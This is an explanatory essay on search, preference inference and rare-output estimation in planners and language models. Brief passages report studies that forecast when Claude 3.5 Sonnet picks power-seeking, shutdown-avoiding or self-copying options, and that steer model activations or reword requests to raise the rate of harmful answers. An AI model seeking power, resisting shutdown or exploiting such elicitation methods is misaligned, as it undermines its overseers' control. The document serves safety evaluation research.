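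People also make mistakes that a search limit doesn't capture. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences together with false beliefs and a weakness for immediate rewards. In their example, an agent walks towards a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way, having passed up a closer branch of the same shop. It may have given in to temptation, it may like the second branch better, or it may not have known that the closer one was open. If it didn't know, its choice is not evidence of how much it liked the closer branch.

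In another test, an agent chose the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. On the third, it took a long way round to the café, as if to avoid temptation. The program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59%, while a version that did not allow for a weakness for immediate rewards inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard, and they list finding a better one as a priority.

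An agent's preferences are harder to infer while it is still learning, because its early choices may be poor by its own standards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer can recover these preferences under some assumptions about how the agent improves, but that recovery cannot be guaranteed under others.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

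These methods rely on an assumption about how the agent plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without such an assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The observer knows the policy and has to find a p and an R that produce it.

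Any reward function is consistent with the observed policy, because some planner always turns it into that policy, if only by ignoring it. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. They add that acting on the wrong reward function could lead to very large losses. Whatever the observer does, there is some possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as in the worst case.

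The usual way out of such problems is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. For a robot that takes route A, the candidates include these:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Minimises cost but misses B | Low cost |
| Reverses its goal, then searches in the same way and misses B | High cost |
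| Follows a fixed rule and ignores its goal | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | A reward for doing exactly what the robot does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | A penalty for doing exactly what the robot does |

The last three explanations are absurd as accounts of what a robot wants, but they are about as short as any explanation can be, because every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the robot's behaviour and these contain almost nothing else. A sensible explanation also has to specify where the agent falls short of its goal and by how much. For people, these details would include why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

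Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. The second row does not depend on this conjecture. Reversing both the goal and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in some languages the sensible explanation is the shortest. But one would have to know that explanation already to design such a language, and their result holds in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also show that counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

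A more practical reply is to make some assumptions. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that did not come from observation. We might assume that a larger search budget doesn't change the robot's goals. That assumption makes the test with a larger budget informative. Without it, someone could insist that the robot does dislike B, but only when it is short of time.

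An observer can also examine the agent's internal decision procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he is ahead. These two procedures lead to the same call but use different information. An observer who could read the procedure could tell her goal, provided that its variables meant what their names suggested.

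This reply is stronger for many AI planners than for people. If engineers wrote the robot's cost function and kept a log of its search, they can check whether the function penalises route B and whether the search reached B. With a neural network, the difficulty about names returns, because a researcher first has to establish that some pattern of activations stands for route B.

### Measuring how well a choice serves a goal

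If we already know what a planner wants, its choice can tell us how well it searched. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring this by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

When a planner reaches the second best of eight outcomes, 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good as the one it reached, which corresponds to 2 bits. A planner that draws 1,000 random plans and keeps the best will typically land in about the top thousandth, or about 10 bits. Each further bit takes about twice as many random plans.

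A planner can score well and still leave many better plans unexamined. The robot with twenty deliveries had about 3.5 billion combined plans. If its planner reaches the top thousandth, about 3.5 million plans are at least as good as the one it chose. If only one plan is best, finding it would score nearly 32 bits.

One can also estimate the size of a random search from the quality of the plan it chose. If that plan is better than exactly 99.9% of possible plans, the most likely number of samples is about 1,000. But a search of 100 samples would choose such a plan about a quarter as often, so a single choice is a poor guide to the size of the search. A planner with a good heuristic may reach the same plan after examining only a few plans.

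The score also depends on the goal. If the robot's goal is a low cost, route A is the second best of three and scores 0.6 bits. If the goal is a low cost without using B, A is the best and scores 1.6 bits. The higher score is not evidence that the robot's goal includes avoiding B, because any choice gets the maximum score if we pick a goal to fit it.

To address this problem, Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer the planner's power, then checking whether the two together predict the remaining evidence with a shorter description than would be needed without them. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads doesn't shorten the description. This test can show that talking about goals is useful for prediction, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument it can't show which goal is the true one, because a goal and its opposite can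 give the same predictions.

Another difficulty is that the score depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen without the planner. Choosing B scores 1.6 bits if every route is equally likely by default, but only 0.15 bits if nine out of ten robots take B anyway.

Readers of the post objected that such a baseline exists only in the observer's mind. Someone in the same discussion suggested measuring it with a controlled experiment. For a tidying robot, one would record what happens to a room with the robot in it, then what happens to an identical room without it. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy by itself, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits.

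An experiment does not resolve the objection that the measure ignores effort. One reader imagines two buttons that take the same effort to press. One creates the best possible world and the other produces a taco, so their scores are vastly different. Critics also point out that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A contributor to *how to measure optimisation power* replies that the measure already accounts for such effort, because a system that spends all its time calculating and achieves nothing scores zero. That reply covers only systems that fail. Two planners that both find route B score the same, even if one examined three states and the other three billion.

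Yudkowsky's measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to correct this by measuring utility relative to the worst outcome and calculating what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an impossible, extremely bad outcome to the list pushes every score towards zero. Another proposal in the post, based on work by John Wentworth, gives scores that double when every utility is doubled, although the scale of utility is arbitrary. Scott Garrabrant has since suggested measuring the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well on average. This avoids both problems but does not give each individual outcome a score.

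### False beliefs that the planner never tests

So far the robot has either disliked B or missed it. It may also have considered B and rejected it because of a false belief, for example that the road is closed. If it never takes B, it may never discover the mistake. Suppose we start with all three explanations equally likely and the search misses B independently on 40% of trips:

| Explanation | Chance of taking A | Probability after one trip | After ten trips |
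|---|---|---|---|
| It dislikes B | 100% | 41.7% | 50% |
| It minimises cost but sometimes misses B | 40% | 16.7% | Under 0.01% |
| It minimises cost but believes B is closed | 100% | 41.7% | 50% |

We cannot tell whether the robot dislikes B or has a false belief about it by watching more trips along A. A larger search budget would not help either, because a longer search still uses the same faulty model. We would have to correct the model, or send the robot along B and let it learn from the result.

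Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such a belief can survive in an agent with unlimited computing power. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives each a prior probability, updates these probabilities as it observes the world, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer can run AIXI, but its failures cannot come from a search that stopped too soon.

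Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They choose any policy that a computer could follow and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever departs from it. They assign this environment a high prior probability.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy is always to take route A. The agent gives the trap a probability of 91% and a normal world 9%. A is worth 0.2 in either case, while B is worth 0 if there is a trap and 0.9 in the normal world. The expected value of B is 0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.9, or about 0.08, so the agent takes A.

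After 10,000 trips, the probability of the trap is still 91%, because A would give the same results in both environments. With these probabilities, the agent would stay with any policy worth more than 0.1, even if a much better one were available.

In a task that rewards predicting bits, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only a third of them right, fewer than by guessing at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to other classes of environment by adding, for each environment, a copy that contains such a trap.

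Leike and Hutter built these priors to make the agent fail, and they call them unnatural. The result shows that an agent can hold a false belief indefinitely, but not that real planners often do. The result also has exceptions. An agent that maximizes only its next reward has no reason to avoid a permanent punishment, and the problem disappears in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, provided the agent looks far enough ahead.

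The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a time as if that environment were the true one. With the probabilities above, the agent would pick the normal world 9% of the time. It would then take B and learn that there was no trap. But exploration can be dangerous when the belief in a trap is true. Leike and Hutter note that one agent that is guaranteed to learn well in the long run has to take actions that it expects to sharply reduce its reward.

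The five-and-ten problem, a puzzle from decision theory, produces a similar mistake by logic alone. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent is a computer program that knows its own code, and it decides by looking for proofs of what would follow from each action. Suppose it considers this pair of statements:

- If I take the $5, I get $5.
- If I take the $10, I get $0.

If the program proves both statements and acts on them, it takes the $5, which makes the first statement true. The second is also true, because the program did not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the pair is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. The program can therefore find a valid proof that leads it to take the smaller note. Whether it does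 depends on how it is built and the order in which it searches for proofs.

The agent's goal is to get more money, it considered both notes, and it proved nothing false. It went wrong by treating one statement as information about what taking the $10 would achieve, when that statement is true only because the agent won't take the $10. One fix is to make the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. In an idealised version with a sound proof system, the agent then can't prove that it won't take an action, which blocks this route to the error.

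This problem arises only when an agent's model of the world includes the agent's own decision. An ordinary route planner does not have it, because it evaluates B by adding up the two legs, and the sum does not depend on whether the robot will take B.

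## Proving or estimating what the unexamined plans contain

An observer who sees the robot take route A could judge its goals better by knowing something about the plans its search left out. Nobody can work through billions of plans, but a planner can often prove that every unexamined plan costs at least a certain amount. When it can't, people can list some of the alternatives or estimate from samples how common the unseen ones are.

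### Bounds from the frontier

Suppose A* has returned route A at a cost of 10 because its estimate for route B was too high. The stops on routes B and C are still on the frontier. Every unexamined plan passes through one of these two stops, because the planner has already expanded everything before them. A lower limit on the cost of going through each stop therefore gives a lower limit on the cost of every unexamined plan.

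The original, admissible estimates supply this limit, which the inflated estimate cannot. They give 4 + 4 = 8 for B and 12 for C. No plan costs less than 8, so the plan with cost 10 costs at most 10/8 = 1.25 times as much as the best one. The true ratio is 10/9, or about 1.11, but the planner would have to expand B to find that out.

In general, let U be the cost of the best complete plan so far and L the lowest value of g + h on the frontier, with an admissible h. Then

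min(U, L) ≤ cost of the cheapest plan ≤ U.

More search can narrow this range from both ends. If the planner expands B, U falls from 10 to 9. The lowest value left on the frontier is then C's 12, so the planner has proved that B is the best route. Better estimates also help, even without more search:

| Estimate of B's second leg | No plan costs less than | Route A costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.5 times the optimum |
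| 4 | 8 | 1.25 times the optimum |
| 5 (the true cost) | 9 | 1.11 times the optimum |

Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl proposed in 1970, fixes the ratio before the search starts. It ranks states by g + wh, where g is the cost so far, h is an admissible estimate of the remaining cost, and w is a weight of at least 1. The search then heads more directly for the goal and usually expands fewer states, and the plan it returns has a cost of at most w times the optimum.

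Suppose the planner accepts a plan with cost U while a lower-cost plan exists. Some state on the optimal plan must still be on the frontier. The planner selected its own plan ahead of that state, so U is at most g + wh, which is at most w(g + h). Since h is admissible, g + h is no more than the cost of the optimal plan, so U is at most w times that cost.

The robot's faulty estimate for B was 8, twice the admissible value of 4, and its other estimates were admissible. By the same argument with w = 2, its plan could cost at most twice the optimum. This bound was certain before the search began, and the frontier then lowered it to 1.25 times the optimum.

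These bounds require a frontier that covers every remaining plan. Beam search discards states, so it has to record the lowest g + h among them. A planner that tries only some of the actions at a state has to keep that state on the frontier, because the untried actions start there. The bounds also require an admissible estimate, which is harder to get. Nobody has a useful one for Go, or for a plan that a language model writes in ordinary prose.

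### Certificates that no cheaper plan exists

A bug in the planner can make a bound wrong. Anyone can check that a plan works by following its steps, but testing rarely exposes a planner that wrongly reports a plan as optimal, as Traytel (2026) points out in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) therefore have the planner write a proof, called a lower-bound certificate, for a separate program to check.

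The certificate describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost paid so far. To prove that no plan costs less than some bound, the set has to meet three conditions:

1. It contains the initial state at a cost of 0.
2. No action leads out of it. Any permitted action takes a pair in the set to another pair in the set.
3. It contains no goal state at a cost below the bound.

Every plan starts inside the set and can never leave it, so its cost must be at least the bound when it reaches a goal.

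Suppose A* returns route B and needs to prove that no plan costs less than 9. This set will do:

| State | In the set if the cost so far is at least |
|---|---|
| Depot | 0 |
| Stop on route A | 3 |
| Stop on route B | 4 |
| Stop on route C | 3 |
| Clinic | 9 |

The first legs cost 3, 4 and 6, so each leads from the depot to a pair in the set. The second legs cost 7, 5 and 6, so they reach the clinic at a cost of at least 10, 9 and 9. The set never includes the clinic at a cost below 9, so the proof is complete.

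The thresholds for A and C come from the heuristic, which puts the remaining cost at 6 or more from each stop, so a robot whose cost so far is 3 cannot finish with a total below 9. In this small model, the checker can confirm that by examining two legs. In a realistic model, an unexpanded state may lead to millions of others, so the heuristic has to supply its own certificate that its estimate is not too high. A* then combines these certificates with a record of the states it has expanded.

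Dold and colleagues explain how to do this for two heuristics. A pattern database stores the costs of solving a simplified task that tracks only some of the variables, and these costs serve as estimates. The maximum heuristic is calculated as if actions never make a fact false and reaching several facts costs only as much as reaching the most expensive one. Dold and colleagues have not yet extended the method to cost partitioning, which they describe as perhaps the most important technique in optimal planning.

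Checking the proof does not require assuming that the search or the heuristic is correct. The proof consists of inequalities between variables that are either 0 or 1, and an existing program, VeriPB, can verify each step. The planner with the faulty estimate could not produce a valid certificate that no plan costs less than 10, because route B costs 9.

Dold and colleagues calculate that logging the proof multiplies A*'s running time by at most a constant factor, as long as the heuristic can also log its part at a constant factor. They derived this bound by analysing the algorithm, and the constant could be 2 or 50. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023) tested an earlier kind of certificate experimentally in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*. They found that checking optimality added noticeable overhead but was feasible, and every certificate they tested was valid. The newer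 format is meant to work with more heuristics.

A certificate's length can still be a problem. The time to check a certificate grows only polynomially with its size, but the certificate has an entry for every state that A* expanded, which can be an enormous number on a hard task.

Traytel has since verified the central argument in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The verification covers the theorem that a valid certificate rules out lower-cost plans and the claim that a finished A* run can produce such a certificate, but not the claims about proof length.

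Certificates can also answer some of the questions about foils that replanning left open. If a user asks why the robot did not avoid B, a certificate for the model without B can prove that no remaining route costs less than 9. Certificates can also show that a task has no solution. For classical planning tasks, this could replace the kind of manual check that the two-rover example needed.

All of this holds only for the model. The checker confirms that the inequalities match the planning task it receives, but it cannot compare that task with the world. If the map omits the footbridge, the certificate for route B is still valid, even though the robot could reach the clinic at a cost of 7 by crossing it.

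### Lists of alternatives

A bound limits the cost of the unexamined plans without describing any of them. A top-k planner provides actual alternatives by returning the k lowest-cost plans instead of one. A simple method is to find a lowest-cost plan, change the model to forbid only that plan, and search again. If each search is optimal, no plan outside the list has a lower cost than the last one on it.

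With k = 2, the robot's planner returns B at 9 and A at 10, so we know that every other route costs at least 10. On larger problems, small variations tend to fill the list. If the robot has twenty deliveries that don't affect one another, the cheapest plan uses route B every time, for a total of 180. Switching one delivery to A adds 1, and switching one to C adds 3.

| Total cost | Number of plans | Plans that use route C |
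|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 | 0 |
| 181 | 20 | 0 |
| 182 | 190 | 0 |
| 183 | 1,160 | 20 |

The 211 best plans never use route C, so a user who asked for the best 200 might think the robot couldn't take it. Symmetry can have an even larger effect. If the robots are interchangeable, as in the earlier example, a list of a thousand plans might contain only copies of one plan. Some planners reduce this problem by counting plans that differ only in the order of their actions as one plan.

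Diverse planning means finding k plans that differ from one another by at least a set amount. A common measure of difference is the share of two plans' actions that appear in only one of them. For the twenty deliveries, we might require any two plans to use different routes for at least ten, which would make the list much more varied.

It would also lose the guarantee about cost. The twenty plans with a total of 181 are all too similar to the cheapest plan to be listed with it, so the second plan on the list costs more than many plans the list omits. The list also depends on how the planner measures difference. Suppose two plans are identical except that in one the robot locks the medicine box before leaving it at the clinic. If the planner counts actions, the plans are nearly the same and it will probably show only one, although a person responsible for the medicine would want to see both.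 A planner can look for that difference only if someone has included it in the measure.

### What repeated samples can rule out

A planner that samples at random can produce alternatives simply by running again. Suppose a type of plan, such as any plan that uses route C, comes up with probability p in each run. If the runs are independent, N runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so it appears at least once with probability

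1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a type of plan comes up once in 1,000 runs on average, there is a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 runs. This probability is easy to confuse with the expected number of appearances, which is 1. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat the two as equal for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. There would be one harmful answer a day on average, but more than a third of days would have none.

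The formula also gives an upper limit on the rate of harmful plans when a test finds none. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 runs would produce no harmful plan about 5% of the time. So if 1,000 runs are clean, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. For more than about 30 clean runs, the 95% limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Runs without a harmful plan | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Cases in a million runs at that rate |
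|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | About 3 |

To bring the last column down to three cases, a tester needs as many clean runs as there will be runs in use.

Even these limits are too optimistic if the tester misses some of the harmful plans. A check that catches only half of them doubles every rate in the table. The limits also apply only to the conditions of the test. They no longer hold if users bring different tasks, or if the planner starts to select among its samples. Suppose a planner draws 1,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest score. A type of plan with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will be among them 63% of the time, and if it outscores all the others, the planner will choose it each time it appears. (The next section explains why a harmful plan might score so well.)

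These calculations require us to name the type of plan in advance. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, deals with types that nobody has thought of. It estimates the chance that the next draw will be of a new type:

chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of draws).

Suppose 1,000 runs produce 40 types of plan, 12 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next run will produce a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is because whichever plan came last would have been new only if no other run had produced its type, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 plans.

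If a safety team inspects all 40 types and approves them, about 12,000 of the next million plans may still belong to types the team has never seen. The team can't tell from the estimate what those types are, but they are probably numerous and individually rare, because a single type with a probability of 1.2% would almost certainly have appeared in 1,000 runs.

The estimate also depends on how we sort plans into types. If we count every distinct sequence of actions as its own type, nearly all the plans may be unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. If we sort them only by whether they reach the clinic, there may be no unique plans, and the estimate is zero. Neither estimate would help much in deciding whether the planner is safe.

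### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Sampling is little help in estimating the probability of an output so rare that it is unlikely to appear in the samples we can draw. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in very small language models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the only randomness came from the input, which the researchers drew from distributions such as English words or fragments of code.

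For each model and type of input, Wu and Hilton picked 256 tokens that the model output between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates on more than four billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would hardly ever produce a given one of these tokens.

One approach Wu and Hilton tested was importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a language model writes a certain harmful plan once in 10,000 runs, and an altered version writes it once in 10. We run the altered version 500 times and get about 50 harmful plans. Each was 1,000 times as likely as in the original, so each counts as a thousandth of a plan. The total is 0.05 plans in 500 runs, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. The original model would probably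 not have written the plan even once in 500 runs. They altered the inputs rather than the model, favouring tokens that pushed the model towards the target output.

Another approach estimates the probability of an output without producing it. In one version, Wu and Hilton split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined each first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 runs into more than four billion artificial ones. They then counted how many would have led to the target token. The estimate can be wrong if the two parts influence each other in ways that correlation does not capture.

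Importance sampling generally gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and if it can't find any, its estimate may be zero, so Wu and Hilton are still interested in the other approach. Their comparison also adjusts each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which someone estimating an unknown risk would not have.

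### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A company that tests a language model on 1,000 queries may later receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast how likely the worst of those later queries will be to produce a harmful answer. For each test query, they measure the probability of a harmful answer, even when that probability is far too low for one to appear in an ordinary test. They then extrapolate the trend among the ten queries with the highest probabilities.

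The trend is a straight line once each probability p has been converted into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries needed to find one that risky. An invented example shows what this implies:

| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
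| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Written as powers of ten, these probabilities are 10^−4, 10^−2, 10^−1 and 10^−0.5, so the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in queries. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family.

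To test the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they counted only one particular sentence as a harmful answer, because a single run of the model is enough to compute the probability of a fixed sentence.

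Across all these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, Jones and colleagues report 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

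A second experiment comes closer to a planner's choice between actions. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model then answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no test instructions had raised the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the average error was 14 points. The model may also act differently in a real task than its answers to two-option questions suggest.

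The total risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If query i has a probability p_i of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n),

which is the earlier formula with a different probability for each draw. Predicting this total from 1,000 queries, Jones and colleagues were wrong by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

A forecast that depends on ten queries can change a lot with a different test sample. The test may also be too small to reach the range where the straight line holds. Most importantly, the forecast requires later queries to resemble the test queries, but people who want harmful answers change their wording until something works. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase.

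### Steering a model towards its rare outputs

Using one fixed sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled each query at least 100 times and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer, but this quickly requires a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues developed a way to measure the probability for each query with less computation.

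They first showed why a single answer is not enough. They gave five open-weight language models 313 harmful requests and compared each model's default answer, produced by always taking the most probable token, with 10,000 random samples.

| Language model | Requests with a harmful default answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
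| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid taking 10,000 samples for every request, the researchers used importance sampling with an altered model. They found a direction in the model's activations that separates refusing from complying and shifted the activations along it, a technique called steering, which made harmful answers much more common.

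A model that differs too much from the original gives unreliable estimates, because a few answers with very large weights can dominate the total. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switched to the original model alone after the first part of the answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, how to mix the probabilities and when to switch. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In some cases, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

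There is little to check the estimates against for much rarer answers. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples and left out requests for which these contained no harmful answer. Yet they report estimates as low as 5 × 10^−12. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

The method can also miss a whole class of harmful answers if the original model sometimes gives them but the steered model almost never does. The estimate will then usually be too low, and nothing in the samples will show it. The estimate also depends on a language model to decide which answers count as harmful. If that model wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will look about eleven times as high.

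Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to bypass the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the riskiest rewording. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the probability is also low for another prompt with the same meaning.

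The researchers then used 30% of these rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. That test was probably easier than a real forecast, because a random split puts versions of the same request in both groups. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason step by step before answering. They describe how to extend it to longer reasoning and conversations, where a planner's rare choices would be more likely to matter.

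### When further search is worth its cost

A planner whose plan may be 25% worse than the best one still has to decide whether to keep searching. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) treats each step of computation as an action that takes time and has an expected benefit. A step is worth taking if the expected improvement in the final choice is worth more than the time it takes. If no step meets that condition, the planner should stop and act.

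Suppose the robot has found route A, with a total cost of 10, and has not expanded route B. It estimates that B's total cost is equally likely to be 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12. Expanding B would save 2 if B's cost is 8 and 1 if it is 9. Otherwise, the robot would keep A and save nothing. The expected saving is (2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.6, so the robot should expand B if the computation delays it by less than 0.6 units. Route C costs at least 12, so expanding it cannot improve the choice and is not worth any delay.

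The result depends on the same estimates that guided the search. If the planner wrongly assigns B a cost of 12 with certainty, it calculates an expected saving of zero from further search and stops with A, although B would save 1. The same error kept B out of the search in the first place. Simon raised a similar objection to the idea of an optimal stopping point.

Calculating the value of every possible sequence of computations would take longer than the search itself, so Russell and Wefald evaluate one computation at a time, as if the planner would act right after it. This can end a search too early. Suppose the best route found so far has an estimated cost of 10, another has an estimated cost of 12, and each expansion can change the second estimate by at most 1. No single expansion can bring it below 10, so each appears worthless, but three together could bring it down to 9.

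The calculation also assigns no value to learning about plans that the robot would not choose, even if its operator wants to know about them. Its errors go undetected, because a planner that stops when the expected saving is too small never measures what it would have saved by continuing. Developers can check for these errors by letting the planner run past that point on a random sample of tasks and comparing the savings it finds with the ones it predicted.

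## Harmful plans that more search would find

A planner that stops early may miss a better plan, as the robot does when it takes route A without examining B. It may also miss a harmful plan that scores well and that a little more search would have found. In that case, the planner avoids harm only because its search is poor, and improving the search makes it dangerous.

### A shortcut through the sterile ward

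Suppose there is a fourth route to the clinic, D, with legs of 2 and 5 and a total distance of 7. It is the shortest of the four, but it runs through a sterile ward, where a robot coming from the corridors could infect patients. The hospital's staff would never allow this, but nobody thought to forbid it in the model, which compares routes only by distance.

Distance is a proxy objective here. A proxy objective is the quantity a planner maximises or minimises in place of what its designers want. The designers want short deliveries that harm nobody. Among A, B and C, the shorter route is also the better one, so the proxy fails only for D.

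Suppose the estimate for B's second leg is 8, the inflated value from earlier sections, and the estimate for D's second leg is 12. A* ranks the four stops like this:

| Stop on route | Cost so far (g) | Estimate (h) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The planner expands A, finds the clinic at a cost of 10 and returns route A. If somebody corrects the estimate for D to 5, D's f falls to 7. The planner then expands D first and sends the robot through the ward, although the goal, the costs and the map have not changed.

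Correcting B's estimate instead would have led the planner to route B at a cost of 9, which is a real improvement. An engineer who tunes the heuristic and looks only at the costs can't tell the good change from the bad one, and D even looks better than B because its cost is lower.

An omission in the objective is harmful only if a plan that exploits it outscores every acceptable plan. If a harmless route cost 6, the planner would take it even after examining D. Before the search reaches D, though, the robot's behaviour does not reveal the omission. A thousand safe trips along A would not show that the objective penalises entering the ward, because with these estimates the planner takes A with or without that penalty.

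### The optimiser's curse

Someone who knew the hospital could have noticed that the objective left out the ward. But choosing the top-scoring plan also favours plans that ordinary errors have scored too highly, even when those errors cancel out on average.

Suppose three routes each cost 10, and the planner's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12. At least one estimate is 8 about 70% of the time. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, which averages about 8.7, although the route's actual cost is 10. With ten such routes, the average lowest estimate falls to about 8.0. The estimate for the selected option is systematically too favourable, even if the estimates for all the options are right on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse.

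Every route in this example costs the same, so the only harm is a wrong prediction. The planner's choice also gets worse when its estimates are more accurate for some routes than for others. Suppose one familiar route costs 10, and the planner estimates this correctly. Several unfamiliar routes cost 12, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 16.

| Unfamiliar routes examined | Chance of choosing one of them | Average true cost |
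|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 11 |
| 2 | 75% | 11.5 |
| 5 | 97% | 11.9 |

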